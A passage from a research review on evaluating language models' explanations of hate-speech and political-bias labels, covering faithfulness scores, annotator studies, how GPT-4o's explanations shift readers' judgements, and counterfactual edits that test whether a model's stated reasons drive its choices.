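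| Target | Whether the explanation names a protected group and connects it to the hateful content |
| Consistency | Whether the quotation score is at least 0.3 and the explanation names a target |

They scored seven models on six datasets. These are some of the results for HateCheck:

| Model | Accuracy | Quotation | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.922 | 0.813 | 0.901 |
| LLaMA-8B | 0.927 | 0.751 | 0.850 |
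| Gemma-27B | 0.851 | 0.334 | 0.727 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.853 | 0.156 | 0.551 |

Gemma-27B and Mistral-7B were almost equally accurate, but Mistral's explanations scored much lower, mainly because masking the words it quoted had less effect.

The quotation component tests faithfulness because it depends on the model's behaviour, not on how convincing the explanation sounds. But a high overall score doesn't show that people would share the model's reason. Suppose a model labels "I love immigrants" hateful because of the word "immigrants", quotes that word, and describes the post as hostile to immigrants. Masking the word lowers the probability of the hateful label and the explanation names a group, so the score is close to 1. The explanation is faithful about which word mattered, but the model is still using a shortcut.

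The score also treats the two labels unequally. For a non-hateful label, the published formula counts an explanation as consistent only if it names no protected group, but the explanation has to name one to get the point for the target. An explanation of a non-hateful label therefore can't score above 0.75. This penalises the explanations we would most want for harmless posts about minorities, because they have to mention the group to explain why the post doesn't attack it.

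As a check, three annotators read 600 of GPT-4o's explanations. When the model's label conflicted with the dataset's, they preferred the model's label 74.8% of the time if its explanation scored above 0.5, and 22.7% otherwise. Hu and Lee conclude that a high score can help find mistakes in the dataset. This is probably true, but the annotators saw the explanations, so a well-argued one may have persuaded them.

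The annotators also judged whether the quoted words influenced the model's prediction. Muscato and colleagues likewise asked people to rate faithfulness by judging whether the highlights reflected what "likely influenced" the model. Because these are human judgements, they mostly measure plausibility.

Another weakness of explanation ratings is that they depend on whether the rater accepts the label. In *Explain the Flag* (2026), people rated a system's explanations of why posts were hateful. Explanations of incorrect labels got lower ratings for content, though they were still acceptably fluent. Raters presumably marked them down because they could see that the label was wrong. They would have no such signal when an explanation cites the wrong cue for a correct label.

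Mothilal, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *Argument-Based Consistency in Toxicity Explanations of LLMs*, tested whether models judge their own reasons to be sufficient. Four models labelled posts from five datasets, including HateXplain, and listed their reasons. The researchers then showed each model its list and asked whether it needed more reasons to justify the label. The largest, Llama-70B, answered that its list was sufficient for more than 90% of the posts. Llama-8B gave that answer for 40% to 60% of them, but added further reasons at least 80% of the time.

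Mothilal and colleagues also asked the models whether each reason was enough by itself to make a post toxic, and the models usually did not confirm that it was. The researchers count this as a failure because, in their view, any single violation should make a post toxic, which seems too strict. Under most definitions, hate speech requires both abuse and a protected target, so a model that lists these as separate reasons would be right to answer that neither is sufficient. Llama-70B's replies may partly reflect this, but some of the smaller models often didn't answer the question at all. Inconsistent answers are a stronger reason to distrust an explanation than consistent answers are to trust it, because a model can repeat the same false account every time.

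### How explanations affect readers

Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues also measured how explanations affect people's own judgements. They recruited 124 Americans online, who each read three short news snippets and labelled them left, centre or right. Participants then saw GPT-4o's label with either a one-sentence or a three-point explanation, and labelled the snippet again. The reference label was the outlet's political rating, which neither the participants nor the model saw. GPT-4o's label matched it only 49% of the time.

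Participants' average confidence rose from 5.29 to 5.75 on a seven-point scale after they saw the explanation. Confidence rose by almost the same amount whether GPT-4o's label matched the outlet's rating (0.46) or not (0.45). Some of the increase may come from reading the snippet twice, since no group labelled it again without help.

Participants changed their labels more often after longer explanations. They changed 37 of 186 labels (20%) after a three-point explanation and 14 of 186 (8%) after a one-sentence explanation. Among those who initially disagreed with GPT-4o, 42% adopted its label after the longer explanation and 15% after the shorter one.

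These changes left participants' overall match with the outlets' ratings unchanged at 47%. Their match rose from 68% to 76% when GPT-4o's label agreed with the rating, but fell from 26% to 18% when it didn't.

An outlet's rating can be wrong for a particular snippet, so some changes away from it may have been reasonable. But two trained annotators matched the ratings on 90% and 82% of the snippets, which suggests most ratings were reasonable. The study also had no group that saw the label without an explanation, so it can't separate the effect of the reasons from the effect of the label. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this and note that the labels also differed between the two groups for the eight snippets mentioned earlier.

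Agreement among participants, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, also rose from 0.18 to 0.28. Schroeder and colleagues found that suggested labels influence people's labels, and explanations may add to that influence. Researchers should therefore collect both labels and reasons from people without the model's help.

### Pairing a stated reason with a controlled edit

A model's stated reason is much more useful when researchers test it as a prediction. If a model labels a sentence biased and cites "finally admitted", changing those words to "said" should make that label less likely.

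Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, tested stated reasons in this way on factual questions. Language models chose among four or six candidates, each with a short profile, and named a rival they had ruled out and what its profile lacked, such as a date of death. Rastogi then added a sentence supplying the missing fact to the rival's profile and asked again. As a control, Rastogi instead added an unrelated sentence of similar length. Rastogi also made both additions to the profile of a candidate the model had not mentioned.

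When three of the models chose among four candidates, adding the missing fact switched their choice to the rival more often than adding the unrelated sentence did (odds ratio 3.57, interval 1.54 to 8.26). The difference was not statistically significant for three other models, or for the original three when there were six candidates.

In the strongest result, with six candidates, the unrelated sentence changed the model's choice more often when Rastogi added it to the rival the model had named than when he added it to the unmentioned candidate. The explanations therefore gave some information about which candidates an edit could affect, but were less clear about why the model had rejected one. In a pilot, about 32% of the specific complaints were also false, because the profile did contain the supposedly missing fact.

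For bias labels, researchers would need at least three edits to each text:

| Edit | If the label changes | If the label stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Neutralise the cited words | The label may have depended on them | Either the reason is wrong or another cue was enough |
| Change a cue the model didn't cite, such as the outlet | The reason may have left out something that mattered | This text gives no sign that the model relies on that cue |
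| Change something irrelevant | The label is unstable, so the other changes mean less | The other changes are more convincing |

Suppose a model labels 200 sentences biased and cites loaded wording each time. Neutralising the cited words changes 120 labels (60%), while an irrelevant edit of similar size changes 20 (10%). The 50-point difference is good evidence that the model often relies on the wording it cites. If replacing the Ledger's name changes 50 labels (25%), the outlet also matters, and the stated reasons are partly right but incomplete because none of them mentions it.

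Real figures may be worse. In the cases that Freedman and Toni tested, removing the attribute a model had named usually didn't change its choice. People also have only partial insight into how much weight they give each cue, so annotators' explanations need the same test, with different people judging the original and edited versions.

If the model and the annotators cite the same words, and those words affect the labels of both, we have reasonable evidence that they share a cue in those texts. To test whether they also apply the same rule to that cue, we need an edit for which the possible rules give different labels. In the toll booth case, people called the excuse irrelevant and the models called it morally wrong. Changing "I stole this car" to "I borrowed this car" removes the wrongdoing but leaves the excuse irrelevant. If a model now accepts the excuse, it was judging the theft, as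 its stated reason suggested, but if it still rejects the excuse, it may have been using the annotators' rule under a different name.
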